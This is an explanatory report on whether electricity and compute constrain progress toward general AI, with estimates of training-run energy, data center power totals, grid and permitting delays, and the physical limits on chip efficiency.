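# Energy and compute as limits on progress toward general AI, and what energy policy can change

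## What it would mean for energy to limit AI

The most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, take enormous amounts of computation to build and use, and computation takes electricity. The companies that develop them have therefore become large buyers of power. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the worldwide power draw of AI computing at tens of gigawatts by mid-2026. Some analysts think electricity is now the tightest limit on American AI, a view set out in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Others think the tightest limit is chips or money. Judging between these views requires a few engineering units and an idea from economics.

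### Power, energy and computation

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over time, measured in watt-hours. A 40-watt light bulb left on for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours, an example from *Measuring electricity* by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. A thousand watts make a kilowatt, a million a megawatt (MW) and a billion a gigawatt (GW), which is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. An average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, equivalent to a constant 1.2 kilowatts, so a data center drawing one gigawatt around the clock uses as much electricity as about 830,000 homes.

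A region can produce enough electricity over a year and still lack the capacity to meet demand on a hot August evening. Capacity is the maximum output of power plants, which ISO New England's *Capacity vs. Energy* distinguishes from the energy they deliver over time. Data centers make such shortages harder to avoid because they need high power for long periods, above all during training.

AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. "Compute" means the computation a developer has or uses, measured in FLOP or in chips. Developers use it first for training, in which a model processes huge quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A recent frontier training run takes about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Ostrovsky calculates that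 if everyone on Earth did one operation per second, this would take about 400 million years. Hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, called GPUs, do it in weeks or months. Training the final version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time someone uses it. A chatbot's reply takes on the order of 100 trillion operations, so one frontier training run takes about as much computation as a trillion replies. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot accounts for 0.6 watt-hours, less than a 10-watt bulb uses in five minutes. This estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

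AI computing doesn't divide neatly into training and inference. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "reasoning" systems that work through intermediate steps before answering. These systems need extra compute each time they are used, and agents that carry out long tasks need even more. Developers also use far more compute on experiments and abandoned models than on final training runs, so a company short of power can keep its next big training run on schedule and still have to do less research.

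Some of the electricity entering a data center never reaches a computer. Engineers track this with power usage effectiveness, or PUE: the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing comes with another 0.2 for cooling, fans, pumps and losses in distribution, as *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* explains, and the theoretical minimum is 1.0. The survey behind Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) found an average of 1.52 across facilities, or 1.36 with larger sites given more weight. New large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. (A low PUE does not mean that the AI chips get nearly everything. Servers contain other hardware too, and Ostrovsky puts the chips' own share below half of the facility's power.)

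These quantities fit into one line of arithmetic:

computing speed (FLOP per second) = facility power ÷ PUE × hardware efficiency (FLOP per joule)

A developer who wants more computation can find more power, waste less of it on cooling, or buy chips that do more with each joule (one watt for one second). Cooling offers the least room for improvement, because lowering a data center's PUE, its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, from 1.3 to the minimum of 1.0 would yield a one-time gain of 30 percent more computation.

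### Why compute matters for capability

More compute lets developers train larger models on more data, which have tended to perform better across many tasks. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this relationship in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times more training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would lift a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) expresses the same pattern as C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b captures the quality of the methods. Because of the logarithm, each equal gain in capability requires multiplying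 compute by the same factor, so steady gains require exponential growth in compute.

Better methods raise b, so developers can also advance without more compute. Over the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, improvements in methods shared across the field were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used for the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold. The effects of methods and compute are also hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many of the measured gains from better algorithms appear only at large scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Because all of this evidence describes the past and much of it rests on one kind of test, it supports the claim that compute mattered more strongly than it supports any estimate of how much a shortage would slow progress now.

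### What "general AI" means here

General AI here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) similarly, as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test ten abilities with methods adapted from human psychology. On their scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, with zero for storing long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not itself general.

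The choice of definition can change whether a given system counts as general AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) illustrates this with the standard of a well-educated adult. A model with vast knowledge but poor memory fails that standard because it must match the adult across the whole range of abilities. A definition based on work is stricter in another respect, because it includes professional know-how that Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out.

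Building the first system that can do nearly all intellectual work is a different task from running enough copies of it to do a large part of the world's work, which would take far more electricity for inference. "Progress toward general AI" refers to the first task, meaning how soon AI reaches a given level of ability.

### A test for a binding constraint

Everything AI needs is limited in some sense, so saying that electricity is limited tells us little. A more useful idea is the binding constraint, which comes from development economics. In the mid-2000s, Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco argued that a poor country has many problems, but that only one or a handful hold back its growth at any given time. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, reviewed studies that had applied this approach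 and found that over 40 percent identified electricity as a binding constraint.

Applied to AI, the test is whether loosening the limit, with everything else unchanged, would speed up progress. If so, the constraint binds. Economists call the gain from one more unit of a scarce input its shadow price, and Oxford Policy Management's *Why do we need diagnostics?* describes comparing shadow prices to find the constraint that matters most. Santos and Hani stress in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that studying one input alone cannot show whether it is the most binding.

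A developer's usable compute is limited by its chips or by the power available to run them, whichever is smaller. If a developer owns chips that would draw 10 GW, including cooling, but can get only 7 GW of power, 3 GW of chips sit idle. Another gigawatt of power would put another gigawatt of chips to work, but buying more chips would add no usable compute. If the developer instead had 7 GW of chips and 10 GW of power, it would have the same amount of working compute, but only more chips would increase it.

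In the first case, if the developer doubles the power supply from 7 to 14 GW, working compute rises only 43 percent, to 10 GW, because chips replace power as the scarce input. Estimates of what more electricity would do for AI can be badly wrong if they ignore this shift.

The AI industry has at different times been short of chips and short of places to plug them in. In February 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was out of GPUs, according to Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*. That autumn Microsoft's Satya Nadella described the opposite problem; TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes him as having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". By June 2026 shortages of memory and chip packaging were again limiting the supply of AI chips, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. Different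 companies can also face different shortages in the same month.

Real constraints are less strict than the example suggests. A company with a fixed power supply can still buy more computation by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. It can also buy more expensive electricity. When xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented portable gas generators that cost much more per unit of output than a large power plant.

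A shortage or a high price does not prove that a constraint is binding, either. McCulloch and Zileviciute found that high electricity prices did not reliably identify the countries where electricity held back growth. They also point to Tanzania, which grew by more than 7 percent a year with only 24 percent of its people connected to electricity, and note that growth itself creates shortages by raising demand. An AI boom would strain power supplies whether or not power limited its pace. Chips sitting idle for lack of electricity are better evidence of a binding constraint, because the other main input is already available.

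### Physics, industry and rules

Constraints that pass the test may have different causes, and the cause determines who can do anything about them. Some limits come from physical law. Thermodynamics, for example, sets a minimum energy for certain steps in computing that no subsidy or statute can lower. Engineers can only find designs that avoid those steps.

Other limits come from what factories and builders can supply in time. A manufacturer could double its output of gas turbines without breaking any physical limit, but it would first need new production lines and trained workers. CSIS reported in 2025 that the major turbine makers already had orders extending past 2028. Builders can put up a gas plant in as little as a year, so most of a new customer's wait was for the turbine.

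The remaining kind of limit comes from rules and institutions, and includes permits, grid-connection procedures, zoning decisions and the consent of neighbors. The cancellation of Digital Gateway, a large data center project planned in Virginia, led Hsiao (2026) to suggest in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* that land, power and community support may now matter as much as chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, lists permitting rules and political opposition among the constraints tightening in the United States.

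Most delays mix the last two kinds, so it is risky to blame only one. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) attributes holdups at data center projects to shortages of equipment and labor as well as late permits. National Center for Energy Analytics' *The rise of AI* argues that the United States is technically able to produce the gas and build the pipelines and plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. That may be right over ten years, but it is less convincing over three, because turbines are backlogged and a faster permit does not move a buyer up the manufacturer's queue.

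### What "short of power" can mean

People who say AI is short of power may be describing several different situations. In one, a region has too few power plants. The United States added 172 GW of capacity on paper between 2010 and the mid-2020s, but much of it was wind and solar, which may not be available when demand peaks, so planners discount each source. CSIS uses discount factors from PJM, the largest US grid operator, which count a gigawatt of nuclear capacity as 0.95 GW and a gigawatt of solar as 0.13 GW. Applying these factors nationally, which CSIS concedes is a rough adjustment, implies that the country's dependable capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk.

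Energy can also limit AI when there are enough power plants but the lines and substations can't carry enough of their power to a data center. Adding generation elsewhere doesn't help such a site. Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, faced waits of up to seven years for electricity.

Energy could also limit AI if enough power is on its way but arrives too late. CSIS uses the term "speed-to-power" for the time a site must wait for electricity, and reports that developers care about it far more than about price. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin, quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, likewise sees local bottlenecks caused by fast construction more than a worldwide lack of electricity. Even Nadella's remark fits here, since he said Microsoft lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power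 ready for the chips.

Whether energy limits AI depends on how soon new power can be supplied as well as how much can be built. A rich country could build many times its present generating capacity in a few decades, but AI developers plan over much shorter periods. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. At that pace, a company facing a three-year wait must request eight times the power it now uses. With a seven-year wait, it must request 128 times as much, and few boards or utilities would commit to that based on a trend alone. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors would rather expand in steps and check the returns after each one, so longer waits between steps slow the growth of compute even when money is available.

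A forecaster can therefore expect that energy won't cap AI progress but may still delay it. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute could keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, but they also list energy among the bottlenecks that might slow progress before then. If power arrived two years late and nothing else changed, general AI would arrive at most about two years later. The delay would be shorter if better chips or algorithms made up for some of the missing power, and there would be no delay if chips had been the scarcer input all along.

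## How much computation and electricity frontier AI uses

AI companies rarely publish how much computation went into a model, and even less often how much electricity it used. Nearly all the numbers in public debate are therefore outsiders' estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing.

### Estimating a training run from outside

An outsider who knows what hardware a company used can multiply four quantities:

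training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilization

xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Utilization, the share of that peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, stays well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If 100,000 H100s ran for three months at 40 percent utilization, they performed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. EPRI gives roughly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which would follow from a somewhat larger cluster or a longer run.

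When the hardware is secret, the estimate can start from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count toward the total.

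Such estimates can be far off, as a case in December 2026 showed. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one, which makes 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Then Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the computation behind Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each, and often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Replying there, Nesov cut his guess to 450 billion active parameters with 60 tokens each, or about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a quarter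 of his earlier estimate.

Estimates based on cost are no more precise. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred a ninefold range of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI had little evidence except comparisons with related models, and it labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP "speculative".

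McCandlish's statement is the firmest information available on 2026 models, but it sets only an upper bound, and because it covers only "most" models, it may exclude those that would use the most electricity. Nesov thinks it is compatible with higher figures for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and supposes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Fable 5.0. He also suspects that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model's total may then leave out the computation used to train the larger one.

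Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is still the largest public estimate for any training run. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less computation to train than Grok 3 did in early 2025.

### The electricity behind one run

Grok 4 is the best example because Epoch AI has estimated both its compute and its electricity use. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 chip performs about 396 trillion operations a second. Dividing Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations by that speed gives 1.26 trillion chip-seconds, or 351 million chip-hours.

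An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but the equipment that supports it also draws power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power at 1,275 watts per H100 and adds about 14 percent for other computing equipment in the building, for a total of 1,453 watts. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and electrical losses raise that to 1,744 watts, so the chip accounts for 40 percent of the power the site must supply for it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports the same share for AI data centers generally.

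The last step is a multiplication:

351 million chip-hours × 1.744 kilowatts = 612 million kilowatt-hours, or 612 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 GWh, about half as much. It based this on an estimate of 246 million chip-hours, which it derived from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up.

| | At 40% utilization and rated power | Implied by Epoch AI's figures |
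|---|---|---|
| Achieved speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 396 trillion | 565 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 351 million | 246 million |
| Watts per chip, with cooling | 1,744 | 1,260 |
| Electricity | 612 GWh | 310 GWh |

Speed and wattage contribute about equally to the gap. A speed of 565 trillion operations a second would be 57 percent of the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, which is high for a large cluster, but only 29 percent of its peak for 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast. xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, or the true total may be below 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The later stage of Grok 4's training, reinforcement learning, adds to the doubt. This stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*,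 xAI said it had used ten times as much computation on this stage as it had for Grok 3. xAI has not disclosed the Grok 3 amount, so the multiple gives outsiders only a rough guide.

Epoch AI's lower wattage figure is easier to defend, because 1,275 watts is a peak rating and servers don't draw their peak for weeks on end. Data from xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis also suggests this. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that the site ran roughly 200,000 H100s and similar chips, plus 30,000 newer ones, on about 300 MW. The rated power of all that equipment adds up to about 350 MW before cooling.

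Utilization could change the estimate much more. Parekh, in *AI*, cites a report that Colossus 1 ran at only 11 percent utilization while xAI trained its Grok models, compared with 40 percent or more at other companies. At 11 percent, training Grok 4 would have taken more than 2,200 GWh and almost nine months on 200,000 chips. xAI released Grok 4 five months after Grok 3, so utilization was probably higher for at least part of the run. A total between 300 and 600 GWh is a reasonable estimate.

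Epoch AI's figure of 310 GWh would supply about 29,000 American homes with electricity for a year. Ostrovsky's comparison with a town of 4,000 people must count all the energy Americans use, including fuel for vehicles and industry. A model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need at most a fifth as much electricity as Grok 4, or 60 to 120 GWh, and less on newer chips. Some capable models also need far less power. EPRI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 3 MW.

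### Experiments, final runs and users

Leading developers use only a small part of their compute for final training runs. Ostrovsky shows that these runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) infers from reported figures that OpenAI's total compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference for users. If both proportions held at the same time, final runs used at most about an eighth of OpenAI's compute, other research used about three-eighths or more, and inference used about half.

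Anthropic spends more on compute for research than for serving customers. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on research compute and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, a figure Epoch AI inferred from Anthropic's profit margin. In the first half of 2026 its compute bill reached $8.9 billion, less than a third of it for serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research has remained a large share of compute spending even though sales have grown very fast. The 2025 split rests on press reports, while the 2026 split comes from a company filing, and spending is an imperfect proxy for electricity use.

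The amounts are tiny for a single user. Ostrovsky's figure for a short chatbot message is 0.6 watt-hours, and measurements of energy per token give a result of the same order. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy use of inference, collects measurements for models with about 65 billion parameters running on H100s. The models used about 3.5 joules per token at 16-bit precision, and about 1.2 joules after engineers compressed the models' numbers to 4 bits. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so a 500-token reply would take between 0.17 and 0.49 watt-hours.

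Agents use much more energy, though the amount varies. Based on the same measurements, an agent that generates a million tokens during a long programming task would use 0.3 to 1 kilowatt-hour, as much as 550 to 1,600 short chatbot messages, not counting the energy needed to read its inputs.

Short messages, even in large numbers, can't account for most of the electricity AI uses. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each sent ten short messages a day, at 0.6 watt-hours each, the average draw would be 250 MW. OpenAI already had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Research and heavier uses must account for most of the difference.

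### World and US totals

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand. Data centers of all kinds, including those that store files and run websites, used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026.

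The 30 GW figure is AI's capacity at the end of 2025, after a year of rapid construction, so multiplying it by all 8,760 hours of the year overstates AI's electricity use. That calculation gives 263 TWh, more than half of all data center electricity. If capacity doubled during 2025, it averaged about 22 GW. Data centers also don't run at full capacity around the clock, as EPRI points out. At an average draw of two-thirds of capacity, AI would have used about 130 TWh, or roughly a quarter of the total. The two-thirds is only an illustration, but AI's share would be well below half at any plausible value.

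Dividing 485 TWh by the hours in a year gives an average draw of 55 GW, but utilities have to plan for the peak, which is higher.

Totals based on chip sales can also overstate how many chips are in operation. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

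The leading developers of general-purpose models use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for xAI, now SpaceXAI. These estimates are highly uncertain, and the range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI disclosed its own capacity, but the main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Much of the remaining computing power is used to recommend videos, select advertisements or run smaller companies' models. These uses compete with frontier development for chips and electricity but do little to advance general AI.

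The world total has grown since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that the AI computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months. They also found that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Applying the American share to the 30 GW gives about 22 GW of AI capacity in the United States at the end of 2025.

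EPRI had put the US figure at only 5 GW in August 2025. A few months of construction cannot explain a fourfold gap, so the two estimates must differ in method or in what counts as AI. The higher estimate, 22 GW, fits better with Ostrovsky's finding that AI now uses a few percent of American electricity. The country draws a little under 500 GW on average, and 3 percent of that is about 14 GW, close to what 22 GW of capacity would draw at two-thirds load.

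Even the largest training runs use little power compared with these totals. EPRI estimated that each drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025, at most half a percent of the world's AI power capacity that December. But such a run has usually drawn its power in one place. In Memphis, xAI's training cluster accounted for 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand.

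## How far today's chips are from physical limits

AI chips have been doing roughly 40 percent more arithmetic per joule each year, according to Epoch AI. If chips were close to a physical limit, those gains would soon end, and any further growth in computation would need a matching growth in power.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. Before a computer resets a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterward it can only be 0. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to make up for that loss of possibilities by absorbing heat:

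energy per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

Today's chips use far more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia specifies that a 100 MW data center can run 40,000 of its current Rubin chips, with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> floating-point operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 0.63 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, or about 220 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. On 4-bit numbers, the energy per operation falls to 0.07 picojoules. Real workloads perform fewer operations per joule than these peak figures.

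The ratio of 220 million greatly overstates the room for improvement, because a FLOP involves far more than one erasure. The older H100 chip, for example, has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or one operation per cycle for every 148,000 transistors. If a typical 10 percent of them switch in a given cycle, an operation takes about 15,000 switches. The chip uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, so each switch uses about 5 × 10<sup>-17</sup> joules, including the energy to drive its wires. That is 17,000 times Landauer's limit, within the range of 1,000 to 1 million that *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives for modern logic gates.

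Many of those 15,000 switches are avoidable in principle. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that an 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it must erase about 8 bits. Allowing 10 erasures per operation gives a limit of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule, about 4 million times Rubin's 8-bit peak.

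Noise keeps ordinary circuits from reaching even that. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and the chance that thermal motion carries the bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e<sup>-E/kT</sup>. With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. In an H100, noise has about 10<sup>20</sup> chances a second to flip a bit, and holding errors to about one a second would take a barrier nearly 70 times higher. Any computation that finishes in a finite time also uses more energy than Landauer's limit because, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains, a system reaches that limit only if it stays in equilibrium throughout.

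### The ceiling for present transistors

A more useful limit is the best that the present kind of chip could ever do. Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging, and the stored energy turns to heat each time. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated its ceiling by adding the two main costs, for transistors and for the wires between them:

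energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire stores at a given voltage. Each quantity was assigned a range of values that an ideal chip might reach.

| Quantity | Today | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | about 5 × 10<sup>-17</sup> J, with wires | 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> to 10<sup>-18</sup> J |
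| Transistors switched per FLOP | about 15,000 (16-bit) | 30 to 3,000 (4-bit) |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> F | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> F |
| Average wire length | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The estimate assumes that the number of wires charged equals the number of transistors switched. Drawing random combinations from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, the ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

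Counting the whole data center's power, energy efficiency could improve about 180-fold over Nvidia's Rubin chips for 16-bit arithmetic, and about 340-fold for 4-bit arithmetic, before reaching physical limits. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

Manufacturers may not be able to achieve another 200-fold gain. Energy use depends on the square of voltage, so cutting voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would reduce the energy used in wires by a factor of 36, but at low voltages a transistor's on and off states are hard to distinguish. Wire capacitance has hardly changed since 2007. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues consulted projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional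 CMOS as fast approaching practical limits, which is more consistent with that roadmap than with another 200-fold gain.

Ho and colleagues called their estimate a first-pass attempt. They do not appear to have revised it, and Forethought was still relying on it in 2025. Its largest omission is memory, because the wire lengths cover only the wires inside an arithmetic unit and leave out the much longer distance to the memory chips.

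### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A computer sends a bit by charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. At today's capacitance, charging one centimeter of wire to 0.7 volts takes about half a picojoule. Ho and colleagues list typical costs for modern chips:

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 0.15 pJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 pJ |
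| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 pJ |

Fetching a single 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as doing arithmetic on it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a higher figure, 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules per 64 bits, for an older generation of chips. AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked close to the processor and, according to slides from Stanford University, needs a quarter as much power per access as ordinary memory modules.

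Chips compensate by using each number many times after fetching it. This works well in training, where large blocks of data pass through the same parameters together. It works less well when a model writes a reply, because the model produces one token at a time and must read its parameters again for each. A data center can serve a hundred users in one batch, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. But every user has a different cache, a record of the conversation so far, and the chips must read each one separately.

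For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache would take 42.9 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. The model would have to read the whole cache for every new token, which takes 1.7 joules at 5 picojoules a bit. The arithmetic for that token takes less than 0.1 joules. Better memory could therefore save more electricity than better transistors in long conversations and agents.

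### Reversible, analog and optical computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Reversible logic keeps enough information to reconstruct the inputs from the outputs, so in principle it can go below the limit. Engineers pair it with adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower voltages gradually and return most of the charge to the power supply. Ho and colleagues excluded such designs from their estimate because the hardware would need a substantial redesign.

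The saving depends on switching slowly, so a developer would need more chips to do the same computation in the same time. That is a poor trade at the prices Ho and colleagues report for 2023, when an H100 sold for $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. It would make more sense for a company that had spare chips but could not get more power.

Analog chips are designed to reduce the energy used to move data. In one design, each memory cell stores a model parameter as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so the chip multiplies and sums without fetching the parameters. However, noise limits precision, and converting the results to digital form takes energy. Optical links send bits as light, which avoids charging a long wire, so their energy use depends much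 less on distance. Most of that energy goes into converting signals at each end.

Patel and Singh think digital processing inside or next to memory is the most promising near-term option. They think photonic chips, which compute with light, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons, are not yet ready for production at frontier scale.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses to contrast biological intelligence with AI. At that rate, a brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years, enough time for a person to grow up and train for a profession. Training Grok 4 took between 300 and 600 gigawatt-hours, roughly 60,000 to 110,000 times as much.

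Nobody knows how much computation the brain does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reports estimates from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The low end counts only the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. Higher estimates add the processing in a neuron's branches before it fires, and then slower chemical signals and the activity of non-neuronal cells. At the brain's 20 watts, the range works out to 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, between 4 and 360 times Rubin's 4-bit peak. Four bits is a reasonable comparison because Ho and colleagues cite estimates that put the precision of the brain's operations near that level. The ceiling for CMOS lies close to the top of this range, so ordinary transistors may be able to match the brain's efficiency per operation.

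Grok 4's training used about 60,000 times as much energy as 30 years of brain activity, taking Epoch AI's lower energy figure. Uncertainty about the brain's computation doesn't affect this total, only how much of the gap comes from the number of operations and how much from the energy used per operation. On the lowest estimate, the brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 years, the same figure that Forethought uses for a human lifetime of learning. Grok 4's training then used about 530 times as many operations and 110 times as much energy per operation. On the highest estimate, it used 5 times as many operations and 11,000 times as much energy per operation. Engineers should look for savings in learning methods if the low estimate is right, and in hardware if the high one is.

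One objection is that the 5 megawatt-hours leave out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure and learning rules produced by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while an AI model's parameters start out random. This is a strong objection to using the brain to predict how much energy it will take to develop general AI, since finding an efficient design may take far more energy than running it. But evolution is a weaker explanation of what adults know. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to set the strength of each of the cortex's 10<sup>14</sup> or more synapses, so people must learn most of the details during their lives. Developers would also need to find a learning method as energy-efficient as the brain's only once, and could then use it in every later training run.

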